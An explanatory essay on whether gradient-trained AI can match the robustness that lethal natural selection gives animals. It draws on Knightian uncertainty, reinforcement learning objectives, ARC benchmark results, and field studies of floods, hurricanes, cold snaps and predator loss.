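# Lethal selection, gradient training and robustness to rare catastrophes

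## The claim and the terms it needs

Natural selection and machine learning both use trial and feedback to produce systems that act in the world, but the feedback differs. An animal that makes a bad enough mistake dies and has no more descendants, whereas a program in training loses some points and continues. Some researchers in machine learning and artificial life think such differences help explain why animals often cope with surprises that defeat trained programs. A stronger version of this claim is that training by small numerical corrections cannot make programs as reliable as natural selection has made animals.

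If a mouse runs across a mown field and a hawk catches it, nothing it did before makes up for the error. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, point to mice's general fear of open spaces and add that mammals' fear responses are fast and lean toward false alarms. This makes sense when a needless dash uses only a little energy and missing a predator is fatal. By contrast, when a simulated robot learning to walk along a ledge falls, the simulator records a low score, puts the robot back at the start undamaged, and begins another run. The robot may walk well after ten thousand falls, largely because of them.

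Selection means keeping or copying some variants in a population and dropping others according to how they performed. Gradient training adjusts a model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The algorithm calculates which small change to all the parameters would most improve a stated objective, makes that change, and repeats. Each step is θ ← θ + η∇J(θ), where θ is the parameters, J is the objective, ∇J gives the direction of steepest improvement and η sets the size of the step.

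Reinforcement learning is a type of problem, usually solved with gradient methods. An agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts and receives a numerical reward. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, meaning reward averaged over all possible runs. Gradient methods and selection are both ways to search for that policy.

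Robustness is how well a system keeps working when something disturbs it or its surroundings. Some disturbances change the system's own parameters, such as a copying error in a gene or the rounding of a network's parameters to fewer digits. Others come from the surroundings and are already familiar, such as a frost, or a gust of wind that the simulator also produced in training. A third kind comes from the surroundings but is new, such as a predator arriving from another continent. A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the disturbance, because a network that works despite noise in its parameters may still fail at the first road sign of an unfamiliar design.

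"Already met" also needs an owner. A once-a-century flood is new to almost every animal alive and old to its lineage.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or evolved and those it later meets. Stakes are lethal when a failure ends the individual or its lineage, so that no earlier or later gain can compensate. The simulated robot faces plenty of disturbance but no lethal stakes, so it is risky to attribute an animal's robustness to either disturbance or lethal stakes without further investigation.

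### Uncertainty about things nobody has thought of

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues made the fullest case for evolution's advantage. Their case mainly concerns new disturbances, and its central concept is Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where one can put probabilities on the outcomes, and uncertainty, where one cannot. Here, Knightian uncertainty means uncertainty about events that nobody can assign a probability in advance because nobody has conceived of them.

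*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* gives the example of someone two hundred years ago who wonders whether physics will be the fastest-moving science of 2023, and spreads probabilities over all the sciences they know or can imagine. Computer science is not on the list. They can set some probability aside for "a science I haven't thought of", but then they are reasoning about their own ignorance rather than about the sciences. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect similar ideas from other fields, including "unforeseen contingencies" in economics and "state space uncertainty" in philosophy, and remark that hardly anyone had worked out how known unknowns, unknown unknowns and "black swans" relate to one another.

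The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, on the ground that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that this blames the agent for failing to foresee everything, however much computation that would take. They also argue that an agent can still act sensibly when it faces events it can't foresee. Carrying spare fuel, for example, is a slight disadvantage for an aeroplane on a normal day, but it helps in all sorts of emergencies that nobody listed in advance.

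Their other example is a network that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. Given an unknown species whose measurements fall among those of known species, the network interpolates and returns an answer as usual, whereas a forager whose life was at stake would leave the mushroom alone.

### Diversify-and-filter, anticipate-and-train

Lehman and colleagues contrast two strategies for an open world, where new kinds of situation keep arising. Under "diversify-and-filter", a process keeps producing varied candidates, and later problems eliminate those that fail. Evolution works this way, as do science and market competition to a large extent. Under "anticipate-and-train", engineers collect a wide range of problems, add whatever variations they can think of, train one policy on all of them until it stops improving, and release it. After release,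 its performance depends on how well it generalises. The strategies differ most in timing. A lineage meets its problems in sequence, each for the first time, while a policy in training practises the same set repeatedly.

They attribute the robustness of evolved organisms to four factors combined. First, the criterion for success is persistence with no time limit; trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years and still went extinct. Second, evolution keeps accumulating different ways of living, each of which is in effect a bet on what the future will be like. Third, organisms are part of one another's surroundings, so an adaptation in one species creates a new and unforeseen situation for its neighbours. Fourth, the search space is open-ended, since mutation can alter any part of an organism, including the machinery by which it learns. Death matters mainly through the first factor,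 so the popular claim that lethal stakes make animals reliable is much narrower than this one.

Lehman and colleagues' leading example is the zebra mussel, which crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and outcompeted native species in waters where its ancestors had never lived. The example is striking but selected, because animals that died in the ballast water or soon after leaving it do not become examples. Selection can only favour what survived past surprises, so expecting the survivors to handle future surprises is itself a generalisation. They base it on the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that an adaptable solution with a long record will probably outlast an untested one. That is plausible, but it relies on the same sort of hope that engineers have for their networks.

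The claim also needs to specify what is robust. Lehman and colleagues observe that even full-scale nuclear war would probably not extinguish life on Earth. This robustness belongs to the whole collection of lineages, most of which would still die out.

### The charges against reinforcement learning

The field's standard formalism is the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves from state to state in a fixed environment and collects reward. Lehman and colleagues make several criticisms of how researchers use it.

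The usual objective is the discounted return, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁, R₂, … are the successive rewards and γ, a number slightly below 1, sets the time horizon. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps ahead gets less than one twenty-thousandth of its full weight, so a disaster at that distance has almost no influence on training. With γ = 0.999, it gets more than a third. Moving γ closer to 1 helps, but makes the estimates noisier and the training slower. Some algorithms drop the discount and maximise average reward instead, but their theory often assumes ergodicity, which implies that no failure is irrecoverable. That assumption is unsuitable for studying catastrophes.

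Training is also usually divided into episodes that each start from a reset state. A simulated robot that strains its motors to finish a little sooner loses nothing by it, because the next episode starts with fresh motors, but in a real robot the wear would accumulate.

Expected reward also ignores variation around the average. If two taxis both arrive in 40 minutes on average, one give or take 5 minutes and the other give or take 20, expected reward doesn't distinguish them, though the difference matters to a passenger with a train to catch. Biologists who study long-run growth use geometric mean fitness, which falls to zero if a single generation leaves no offspring. Some machine learning methods do penalise variance or guard against the worst case, but Lehman and colleagues reply that the field's best-known results rarely use them, and that these methods cover only the range of environments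 the experimenter thought to include.

The last criticism is that developers train one policy and deploy many copies of it, so a flaw that caused one failure in the simulator can cause hundreds on the same day, for instance when a whole fleet of cars meets the same freak weather. Most wild populations vary genetically, so what kills one animal may spare another.

### Does the search algorithm matter?

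None of these charges is specific to gradients. Suppose an experimenter instead uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best members of a population and fills the next generation with mutated copies of them. If the experimenter scores each candidate by its average reward over the same sealed episodes and installs the winner in every robot, the result has all the same defects. This is the best argument for the view that the objective and the training conditions determine how robust a system is, and that the choice of search algorithm matters little. The mushroom example also supports this view, since a designer could add unfamiliar, deadly mushrooms to the training set, attach a huge penalty to eating them, and use gradient training to make the network avoid strange mushrooms.

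Lehman and colleagues mostly agree with this. They say they are not recommending evolutionary algorithms over other methods. Most such algorithms search for a single best solution in a fixed environment, and the population soon converges on one type because every candidate competes with every other. By the paper's four factors, these algorithms should do no better than reinforcement learning.

The remaining case for evolution rests mostly on what the search can change. Gradient training normally adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed layout, and it favours layouts with well-behaved gradients. Evolution can rewire the animal. A frightened mammal reacts faster partly because its response uses less neural processing, a shortcut unavailable to a network with one fixed path from input to output. But freedom to change the architecture is separate from the rule for choosing among candidates,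 and an experiment that varies both at once cannot show which one helped. Any comparison should therefore separate the objective, the disturbances met during training, the search algorithm, and what the search may alter.

The contrast with biology may also be less sharp in theory than it looks. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that the Modern Synthesis, the standard twentieth-century account of evolution, resembles machine learning in treating adaptation as statistical optimisation of an averaged final score. If this is right, the objection to averages also applies to the textbook model of evolution, though not necessarily to evolution in nature.

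### Scale, and the ARC puzzles

Another reply to Lehman and colleagues is that bigger models and broader data will be enough. They take this seriously. The training data of a model trained on much of the internet includes something similar to most of what people ask of it, and they call the success of such a model an incredible discovery. They also grant that the failures of current models keep changing. But they doubt that coverage plus generalisation extends to tasks with little support in the training data. Their evidence includes ARC, a series of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet devised to test this.

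ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public, with no training, solved every task. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the organisation that runs the tests:

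| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

The leap between July and September is partly due to the test setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the strongest GPT-6 model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on a setup that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Even the lower score is far above any from the spring. On the second setup, the model also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it was not just trying actions at random.

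Smaller systems have also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 score in the 2026 contest, where entries must run offline, was 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The best ARC-AGI-3 entry reached 72.56%.

ARC is therefore no longer good evidence that trained models cannot learn new skills. It is harder to say whether scale is the reason. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is the gradient-based recipe that Lehman and colleagues criticised. But much of the adaptation happens after training. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest system that trains no parameters on the test games. It tries short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and discarded hypotheses. Its top submissions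 scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, which Frieder attributes to a combination of many design and training choices. Proposing rules and discarding the ones that fail looks rather like small-scale diversify-and-filter, done within a single run by a network that got its abilities from gradient training.

However, the games are a mild test. ARC Prize itself points out that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, unlike the real world. A wrong move only wastes a few actions, so the scores provide evidence about how models handle new surroundings, but hardly any about how they handle lethal stakes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, called the GPT-6 result impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected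 plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

The claim that gradient training cannot match selection might mean that matching it is impossible in principle, that nobody has done it with current methods, or that it is possible but takes more resources. People switch between these meanings, and different evidence bears on each.

Little supports the claim of impossibility in principle. The closest thing to an argument for it is that the Markov decision process leaves no room for Knightian uncertainty. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), a follow-up that sides with Lehman and colleagues, argues that optimisation handles known unknowns, open-ended search handles unknown unknowns, and optimisation alone is incomplete. But a gap in the theory behind a training method does not determine what the trained network will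 do. As Lehman and colleagues stress, evolution had no theory at all, and the mussels were no less robust for it.

Reinforcement learning can also be extended to represent one form of Knightian uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents an agent that chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks new values at every step. The agent puts no probabilities on what the mechanism will do. It compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and plays the second machine, and it sticks to that choice even after a run of wins on the first. This form of uncertainty is limited, because somebody had to specify the two machines and their ranges beforehand, and this agent, like any other, cannot account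 for an event outside that description.

Lehman and colleagues write that machine learning rarely uses diversify-and-filter, but that "nothing in principle prevents" it from doing so. They suggest, for example, training many different solutions to the same everyday task and then discarding those that fail on unusual cases. They also see promise in population-based training, where many models learn by gradient in parallel and copies of the better ones replace the worse ones. Their claim is about current practice, so it can become outdated, and the ARC scores show how quickly this can happen to part of it. Other parts have held up better, since a puzzle score has no bearing on whether a thousand copies of one policy will fail together.

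The remaining reading compares the resources that evolution and engineers use. It is probably the most useful reading and the hardest to test, because the resources differ in kind. Evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of deaths. Engineers use computation and the labour of thinking up what might go wrong. They can also run selection in a simulator, with millions of simulated deaths, but a simulated animal can only die of something that the simulator contains.

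## Floods and hurricanes as agents of natural selection

A disaster can kill most of a population without making the survivors' descendants any better prepared for the next one. Whether they become better prepared depends largely on how often the disaster comes, how many animals it reaches, and how much protection harms the animals in ordinary years. Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, worked this out with a model of a bird that nests in riverside reeds.

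Each bird inherits its nest height from its parent. Low nests are safer from aerial predators, but a flood destroys every nest below the water level. Height, z, runs from 0 at the ground to 1 at the top of the reeds, and a share 1 − z of the chicks survives in a nest that stays dry. Floods reach a height of 0.4. In a ground nest, therefore, all the chicks survive a dry year and none survive a flood, while in a nest at flood height 60% survive every year. A nest between these heights loses some chicks to predators in dry years and still loses all of them in a flood.

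Building at flood height is an example of bet-hedging, in which a trait lowers success in normal times and raises it in extremes, so that success varies less.

### Adding and multiplying

If every bird breeds once and a flood reaches all of them, a lineage's successes multiply from year to year. Suppose a lineage doubles in one year and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in the next. Its average growth factor is 1.2, which looks healthy, but after the two years only 0.8 of it is left. Geometric mean fitness avoids this mistake. It is the steady yearly factor that would lead to the same final size, in this case √0.8, or about 0.89. When floods come in a share p of years, it equals

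G(z) = M(z)^(1−p) · E(z)^p

where M(z) is the success of a nest at height z in a moderate year and E(z) is its success in an extreme one. It is a product, which is why one generation without offspring brings it to zero.

If a bird nests many times in its life, or if each flood reaches only some of the nests, successes elsewhere can make up for a failure. The arithmetic mean is then a better guide:

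A(z) = (1−p) · M(z) + p · E(z)

Expected reward is this kind of additive average. It gives the ground nest a score of 1 − p, so the ground nest scores higher than the higher nest unless floods come in more than four years out of ten.

Most real cases lie somewhere between the two. Haaland and Botero cover them by adding the scope of a flood, s, which is the share of the population that it affects:

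F(z) = M(z)^(1−p) · [(1−s) · M(z) + s · E(z)]^p

The square brackets contain the average over all nests in a flood year, and the exponents then multiply good and bad years together. When s = 1, this is just the geometric mean. For a ground nest it simplifies to (1 − s)^p, which gives the following scores for birds that nest once:

| Nest | Flood 1 year in 20 (p = 0.05) | Flood 1 year in 4 (p = 0.25) |
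|---|---|---|
| Ground, floods reach half the nests | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Ground, floods reach 90% | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Ground, floods reach all nests | 0 | 0 |
| At flood height | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When floods reach 90% of the nests, building on the ground does better in the long run than building higher if the floods come about every twenty years, but not if they come every four. Even with a flood every four years, building higher does better only if each flood reaches more than 87% of the nests. With one every twenty years, the flood has to reach more than 99.99%, which leaves less than one nest dry in a colony of 5,000.

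A flood can drown nearly every chick in a colony without selecting for protection. This matters for the popular claim about lethal stakes, because individual animals die every day, but selection for caution that is otherwise a disadvantage requires a threat to almost the whole lineage at once.

### What happened in the simulations

Haaland and Botero then simulated the evolution of such colonies. Each colony began with 5,000 asexual birds nesting at random heights, and the reeds had room for 5,000 adults. A bird could raise up to five chicks per nesting attempt, and one chick in a thousand inherited a slightly altered nest height. They ran every combination of flood frequency, flood scope and number of nesting attempts 100 times, with each run lasting 2,000 generations.

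Almost every surviving population ended up nesting either on the ground or just above flood level. Higher nests evolved where floods were frequent and widespread and the birds had few nesting attempts. Birds with many attempts mostly nested on the ground, since one flood destroyed only part of their lifetime's output. They were still at risk from a run of floods in one season. If each of five attempts has an independent one-in-four chance of meeting a flood that covers all the nests, all five fail about once in a thousand years, or about twice per simulation.

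The most instructive failures occurred where floods were rare, reached every nest, and hit birds that had only one or two nesting attempts. In a dry year a ground nester raises 1.67 times as many chicks as a bird at flood height, and ten dry years in a row would multiply its numbers about 165 times relative to its neighbours'. Mutants that nested low therefore took over during the long dry spells, even though the geometric mean of a ground nest is zero here, and many of these populations died out after the next floods. Selection works through each year's births and deaths, and these do not depend on the geometric mean, which describes which lineages will still exist after many floods.

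More frequent floods greatly reduced extinctions in these populations, because the ground nesters no longer had time to take over. Regular small exposures to a danger can thus be safer than long periods without it. Something similar is true of trained agents, which can forget dangers they stop encountering.

Haaland and Botero conclude that faster trait evolution generally hinders adaptation to rare extremes, because it helps unprotected types replace bet-hedgers in the years between them. They suggest that such extremes may favour lower mutation rates, or bodies that develop the same trait despite mutations. But extinctions became rarer in one variant of their model, where a single mutation could take a lineage from low to high nesting. Faster evolution seems to hurt when it erodes protection between floods and to help when a population has to regain protection quickly.

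### Protection against the wrong flood

After 2,000 generations, Haaland and Botero raised the height, scope or frequency of the floods by 0.1 and followed the survivors for another 200 generations.

Populations with high nests coped well when floods became more frequent or more widespread, but they were highly vulnerable when the water rose from 0.4 to 0.5. Their nests were just above the old flood level, and predators and floods had removed most of the variation in height, so few birds with higher nests were left to rebuild the population. Deeper water made no difference to ground nesters, whose nests already flooded. But more frequent or more widespread floods left them with too few successful nests, and small mutations could not raise the nests to a safe height in time.

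These populations had all lived with lethal floods for 2,000 generations, and the high nesters had evolved protection, yet a modest change in the wrong direction was enough to endanger them. In this model, a long history of deadly events does not guarantee that a population can withstand a worse event of the same type.

Two variations helped. When flood height varied from year to year, the high nesters evolved to build a little higher, which gave them a margin of safety but lost them more chicks to predators. When adults lived for many years and floods killed only chicks, both types could coexist, because long-lived birds could wait out the bad years. These mixed populations were much less vulnerable to all three changes. This supports what Lehman and colleagues say about diversity, although the diversity here is a by-product of long lives and overlapping generations.

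Haaland and Botero apply the same reasoning to wildfires. Fire suppression makes fires rarer but lets fuel build up, so the fires that do break out are more intense. Trees that evolved thick bark under the old pattern may face fires too hot for their bark, and in the longer intervals between fires, plants that grow faster but resist fire less may also outcompete them.

### Lizards before and after two hurricanes

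Field evidence on such questions is scarce because biologists rarely happen to measure a population just before a catastrophe. In 2017 a team including Colin Donihue and Anthony Herrel measured *Anolis scriptus*, a small climbing lizard with adhesive toepads, on Pine Cay and Water Cay in the Turks and Caicos Islands, where a campaign to eradicate rats was about to begin. They finished on 4 September, four days before Hurricane Irma struck with sustained winds of 265 km/h. Hurricane Maria followed two weeks later.

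The team returned in October. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Leggy lizards don’t survive the storm*, they walked the same routes, found noticeably fewer lizards, and measured just under 100. The survivors' toepads averaged about 9% larger on the front feet and 6% larger on the back feet, Smithsonian Magazine reported. They also had relatively longer front legs, shorter thighs and smaller bodies. The changes went in the same direction on both islands.

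*Hurricane-induced selection on the morphology of an island lizard* reports that the researchers had expected survivors to have larger toepads and longer limbs, which help a lizard hold on, and were surprised by the short thighs. To see how lizards behave in strong wind, they put some on a wooden perch and turned on a powerful leaf blower, with a net behind to catch them. The lizards moved to the sheltered side and clung on. Many lost their grip with the back legs first, because their thighs stuck out and caught the wind. This is a plausible reason why short thighs might help, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result, so the toepads, which they had predicted, are stronger evidence.

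This kind of comparison shows that the average changed, but it cannot show directly which lizards died, because nobody had marked them. In 1898, by contrast, the biologist Hermon Bumpus could compare the bodies of sparrows that died in a snowstorm with those of the birds that lived. The anole researchers concede that the storm might have blown in lizards from another island, that clinging might have lengthened the survivors' front legs, or that conditions after the storm might have caused the selection. They think selection by the wind is the best explanation, and the matching changes on two islands make coincidence less likely.

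Surveys of survivors also share the weakness of the zebra mussel example. If a hurricane had killed every lizard on a third island, the average would have included no toepad measurements from that island.

### The next generation, and 188 species

Selection only has lasting effects if the survivors pass on the traits that saved them. *Hurricane effects on Neotropical lizards span geographic and phylogenetic scales* (Donihue, Kowaleski and colleagues, 2020) describes a return visit 18 months after the first survey of the survivors, when the researchers caught 117 lizards. From growth rates, they estimated which of these had hatched since April 2018, too late to have come from eggs that were in the ground during the storms. These young lizards had toepads about as large as those of the hurricane survivors, and larger than those of the lizards measured before the storms. The change is therefore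 hard to explain as a temporary effect that clinging had on the bodies of individual lizards.

They then asked whether the effect lasts for decades. Across 12 island populations of the brown anole, those that had experienced more hurricanes in the previous 70 years had larger toepads for their body size. The same was true across 188 anole species, after allowing for how closely the species are related. Hurricane history accounted for about 20% of the variation in front toepad size and 13% in back toepad size. The type of habitat a species specialises in accounted for 27% of each. Tree height, temperature and rainfall showed no significant correlation with toepad size.

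It is puzzling that the effect lasts. In *Lizards, toepads, and the ghost of hurricanes past* (2020), Huey and Grant ask why selection would not favor small toepads again after a hurricane if it favored them before. Decades can pass between hurricanes, which leaves plenty of time for a reversal. On one Galápagos island, alternating wet and dry extremes selected the finches in opposite directions and erased the changes within decades. Huey and Grant suggest that weaker storms might maintain selection on the anoles, or that hurricanes might alter the vegetation for so long that selection continues well after the storm.

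Huey and Grant also doubt that lizards cling to their perches during a hurricane, since other lizards usually take cover well before a storm gets bad. A tight grip might matter mainly when the storm arrives at night and finds anoles asleep on exposed branches, or when lizards have to climb through the wreckage afterwards. In response to the wreckage idea, the researchers argue that places with many hurricanes have shorter trees, and anoles on low perches usually have smaller toepads, so vegetation alone should have produced smaller toepads in those places. Huey and Grant point out that nobody had yet collected genetic data on the toepads or watched an anole in a hurricane.

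Haaland and Botero regard these anoles as bet-hedgers, like the high-nesting birds in their model, because Caribbean island species have much larger toepads than mainland ones even though large toepads require more energy. They predict that the lizards can withstand more frequent hurricanes but may be in danger from stronger ones. A normal flood in the model kills none of the high nesters' chicks and so changes nothing, whereas the anoles' average toepad size did change, which implies that many lizards had less protection than the 2017 storms required.

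To help the lizards, Haaland and Botero propose wind refuges where part of the population could escape the strongest gusts. The refuges would give the population more time to adapt, but according to Haaland and Botero's own formula, they would also reduce the scope of each hurricane and so weaken selection for a strong grip.

### A forest where nothing much changed

The same two hurricanes also hit Puerto Rico, where Acevedo, Clark and colleagues (2022) found no such effect in *Anolis gundlachi*, an anole of shady forests (*No evidence of predicted phenotypic changes after hurricane disturbance*). They measured 216 adults across three surveys, one in January 2017, before the hurricanes, and the others four and fifteen months after them. Neither body size nor the length of the upper front leg changed clearly. If anything, the forearms were about 9% shorter by the last survey, the opposite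 of what the clinging hypothesis predicts.

Hurricane Maria removed about half of the greenery at the Puerto Rican site, where the lizards had gone some 19 generations without a major hurricane. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the forest there differs from small cays in where a falling lizard lands. On a small cay, the wind can carry it out to sea. The Puerto Rican site is at least 10 km from the coast, and a lizard that loses its grip there may well survive on the forest floor. In Haaland and Botero's terms, the same wind would then have a smaller scope in the forest, and selection for grip would be weaker.

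This explanation fits the model well, but Acevedo and colleagues proposed it after the fact, and they had no data on toepads, the trait with the best evidence from the Turks and Caicos. *Geometric Morphometric Assessment of Toe Shape in Forest and Urban Lizards* (Michaud, Hagey and colleagues, 2023) compared another Puerto Rican anole, *Anolis cristatellus*, before and after the hurricanes, and found that toe shape changed differently in forests and in towns.

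### What a cold winter selected

A cold snap in the southern United States in the winter of 2013–2014 was a better-controlled case. Shane Campbell-Staton had just tested green anoles at five sites between Brownsville, at the southern tip of Texas, and Hodgen, Oklahoma, to find how cold they could get before losing coordination. That winter, Brownsville had 28 more days below the local lizards' average limit than the year before, an increase of 165%. The increase was much smaller at the northern sites.

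Campbell-Staton, Cheviron and colleagues (2017), in *Winter storms drive rapid phenotypic, regulatory, and genomic shifts*, report that the Brownsville survivors tolerated lower temperatures in April 2014 than lizards there had the previous summer. Lizards can also adjust to cold for a season without any selection, so the team went back in late July, when the heat should have undone any such adjustment, and found that the greater cold tolerance had persisted. Victoria, the next site to the north, showed a similar shift, but the three sites beyond it showed none. This pattern matches where the winter had been most unusual.

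In the liver cells of Brownsville survivors, the activity of several groups of genes had also moved toward the pattern typical of Oklahoma. Campbell-Staton and colleagues found 14 regions of the genome that differed between lizards from before and after the winter, and four of these also differed between Brownsville and the northernmost site. They compared only eight lizards from each year, so any one region may be a false positive, but the changes in physiology, gene activity and DNA were all in the same direction.

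The Brownsville population could quickly become more like one that already lived with hard winters because some of its members already had the necessary variants. A cold snap cannot produce a variant that no lizard carries, and it may remove others that would have been useful later. Campbell-Staton said in the University of Illinois' *Lizard blizzard survivors tell story of natural selection* that the lizards that died may have had the genes to survive a heat wave or a drought, and that those lineages are now essentially gone. Jensen and Leigh (2022), in *Using temporal genomics to understand contemporary climate change responses in wildlife*, describe such losses in two frog species in the same area, which were more inbred and had less genetic variation after a forest fire. One of the species later recovered fully.

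Selection by catastrophe can therefore make a population more robust to one disturbance while reducing its ability to meet a different one.

### Losing fear

Caution toward predators takes time and leaves food uneaten every day. If Haaland and Botero's results for dry spells also apply to predators, this caution should fade when predators disappear.

In 2003 Australian conservationists moved northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, to an island without predators. Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *Data from: The perils of paradise*, later tested how quolls responded to the scent of dingoes and feral cats. Wild mainland quolls recognised and avoided the scents. Their captive-born young did too, though they had never met either predator, so the response does not depend on experience. After only 13 generations, island quolls showed no sign of recognising or avoiding the scents.

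Quolls had lived alongside dingoes for about 8,000 years. Yet when conservationists tried to reintroduce island quolls to places with predators, dingoes killed so many that the attempt failed, according to *Training fails to elicit behavioral change in a marsupial*. Teaching captive quolls from the island stock to avoid predator scent also failed. Bolder quolls may have outbred fearful ones on the island, but the founding animals might also have happened to be less fearful. In either case, the long history with dingoes gave the island animals no lasting protection.

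Other losses happen too quickly for selection to be the main cause. In *Rapid loss of antipredatory behaviour in captive-bred birds*, researchers showed a model predator to parrots and songbirds from the pet trade. About 94% of birds from wild-caught species reacted, compared with 11% of those from captive-bred species. Within the same species, 90% of wild-caught birds reacted but only 10% of captive-born birds did, and many of the captive-born birds were first-generation. One generation is hardly enough to breed out a response. These birds probably never learned it, so part of the reliability that people attribute to ancestral deaths comes from each animal's own experience.

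Animals don't always lose their fear of a predator after they stop living alongside it. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* notes that California ground squirrels can still recognise rattlesnakes in populations that have lived apart from them for more than 70,000 years. The paper discusses two explanations. One is that a response to a missing predator survives as long as other predators remain, because the same vigilance works against all of them. Kangaroos and wallabies fit this pattern, since species that lost all their predators soon lost their defences, while those that lost one or two changed little. The other is that an old response persists if keeping it barely reduces the animal's fitness.

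The time that caution takes up also seems to affect how quickly domesticated animals lose their defences against predators. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene* reports that herbivores lost these defences faster than omnivores or carnivores did, and explains that herbivores have to spend a great deal of time eating poor food, which needless caution leaves them less time to do. But wasted time and energy cannot be the only factor. The University of Cambridge describes small ground finches in the Galápagos that remained fearful for several generations after people had removed the introduced predators, even though fleeing unnecessarily used up time and energy that they could have spent on feeding and breeding.

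Conservationists may be able to make use of lethal selection. Predator-free reserves have saved several mammals from extinction, but animals from them often survive poorly when released elsewhere. *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits* proposes keeping a few predators in the reserves. The predators would kill some animals, but the rest of the population may stay fit for release.

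### Threats without a history

The animals' ancestors had faced all of these hazards. The quolls, however, had been moved because of a new one. Cane toads, which people had introduced to Australia, were spreading into their range, and quolls that attack the poisonous toads die. Thousands of generations of survival had not prepared the quolls for this kind of prey. Such cases are not unusual. *Sustained predation pressure* reports that invasive predators have played a part in the extinction of close to 150 bird, reptile and mammal species.

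Invasive species, such as Lehman and colleagues' zebra mussels, are the obvious counterexample, since they flourish in surroundings that are new to them. But an invasion is also new to the native animals. Cats and Australian marsupials had no history with each other. Both descend from unbroken lines of survivors, so that ancestry cannot explain why the cats did so much better. Part of an invader's success may be that its prey doesn't recognise it.

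A species can invade successfully and still be robust only to the conditions it has met so far. Burmese pythons coped with new prey and a new continent when they established themselves in Florida, but large numbers of them later died over a few cold nights in a rare freeze. Jensen and Leigh cite a study that found signs of selection in the survivors, at genes that may be linked to tolerance of freezing.

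Miami's introduced lizards may have coped with cold in a different way. After a cold snap there, the species researchers tested could withstand temperatures 1 to 4°C lower than before, and all had about the same limit, 5.5°C, despite large differences in size and habits. Science News' *How frigid lizards falling from trees revealed the reptiles’ growing cold tolerance* suggests that the cold may have killed the less tolerant lizards, or that the survivors' bodies may have adjusted. The team tested again ten weeks later to rule out a very quick adjustment, according to WISH-TV's *Florida’s falling lizards are getting used to cold winter temperatures*, but slower adjustment remains possible.

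Some of these lizards can adjust within a single life. *Climatic niche shift predicts thermal trait response* compares two populations of the Puerto Rican anole *Anolis cristatellus* introduced separately to the Miami area. After four weeks in cooler laboratory conditions, lizards from South Miami tolerated more cold than before, but those from Key Biscayne did not. The same difference appeared outdoors in winter. An animal that can adjust this way may survive a type of cold that none of its ancestors met, without any of its neighbours dying first.

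## Reinforcement learners that forget their catastrophes

Unlike a lizard, an agent in a simulator can learn from its own deaths. How much it learns depends on how often it dies in training and how many points it loses each time.

Suppose a policy earns R points in an ordinary episode and has a chance p of a disaster that costs C points. Its expected reward is J = R − pC. Training can change p, so the gradient is

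∇J = ∇R − pC · ∇log p

where ∇log p is the direction in which the disaster's chance rises fastest, in relative terms. The disaster's weight in the update is therefore its probability times its cost. A disaster with a chance of one in a million and a cost of a million points has a weight of 1, the same as a loss of two points in half of all episodes.

The learner estimates this gradient from a sample of episodes, which usually doesn't include a rare disaster. In 100,000 episodes, a one-in-a-million event is absent with probability (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 0.9. So in about nine training runs out of ten, the disaster has no influence on the policy, however large the penalty. In the tenth, it typically happens once, which is ten times its true rate, so it gets ten times too much weight. These errors average out only over many training runs. A 95% chance of the event occurring at least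 once in a run requires about three million episodes.

With importance sampling, engineers can make a simulator produce rare events more often than they would really happen, and the algorithm scales down their weight to compensate. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* to estimate the probability of rare events with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the methods they compared it with. Importance sampling only works if the simulator is able to produce the event.

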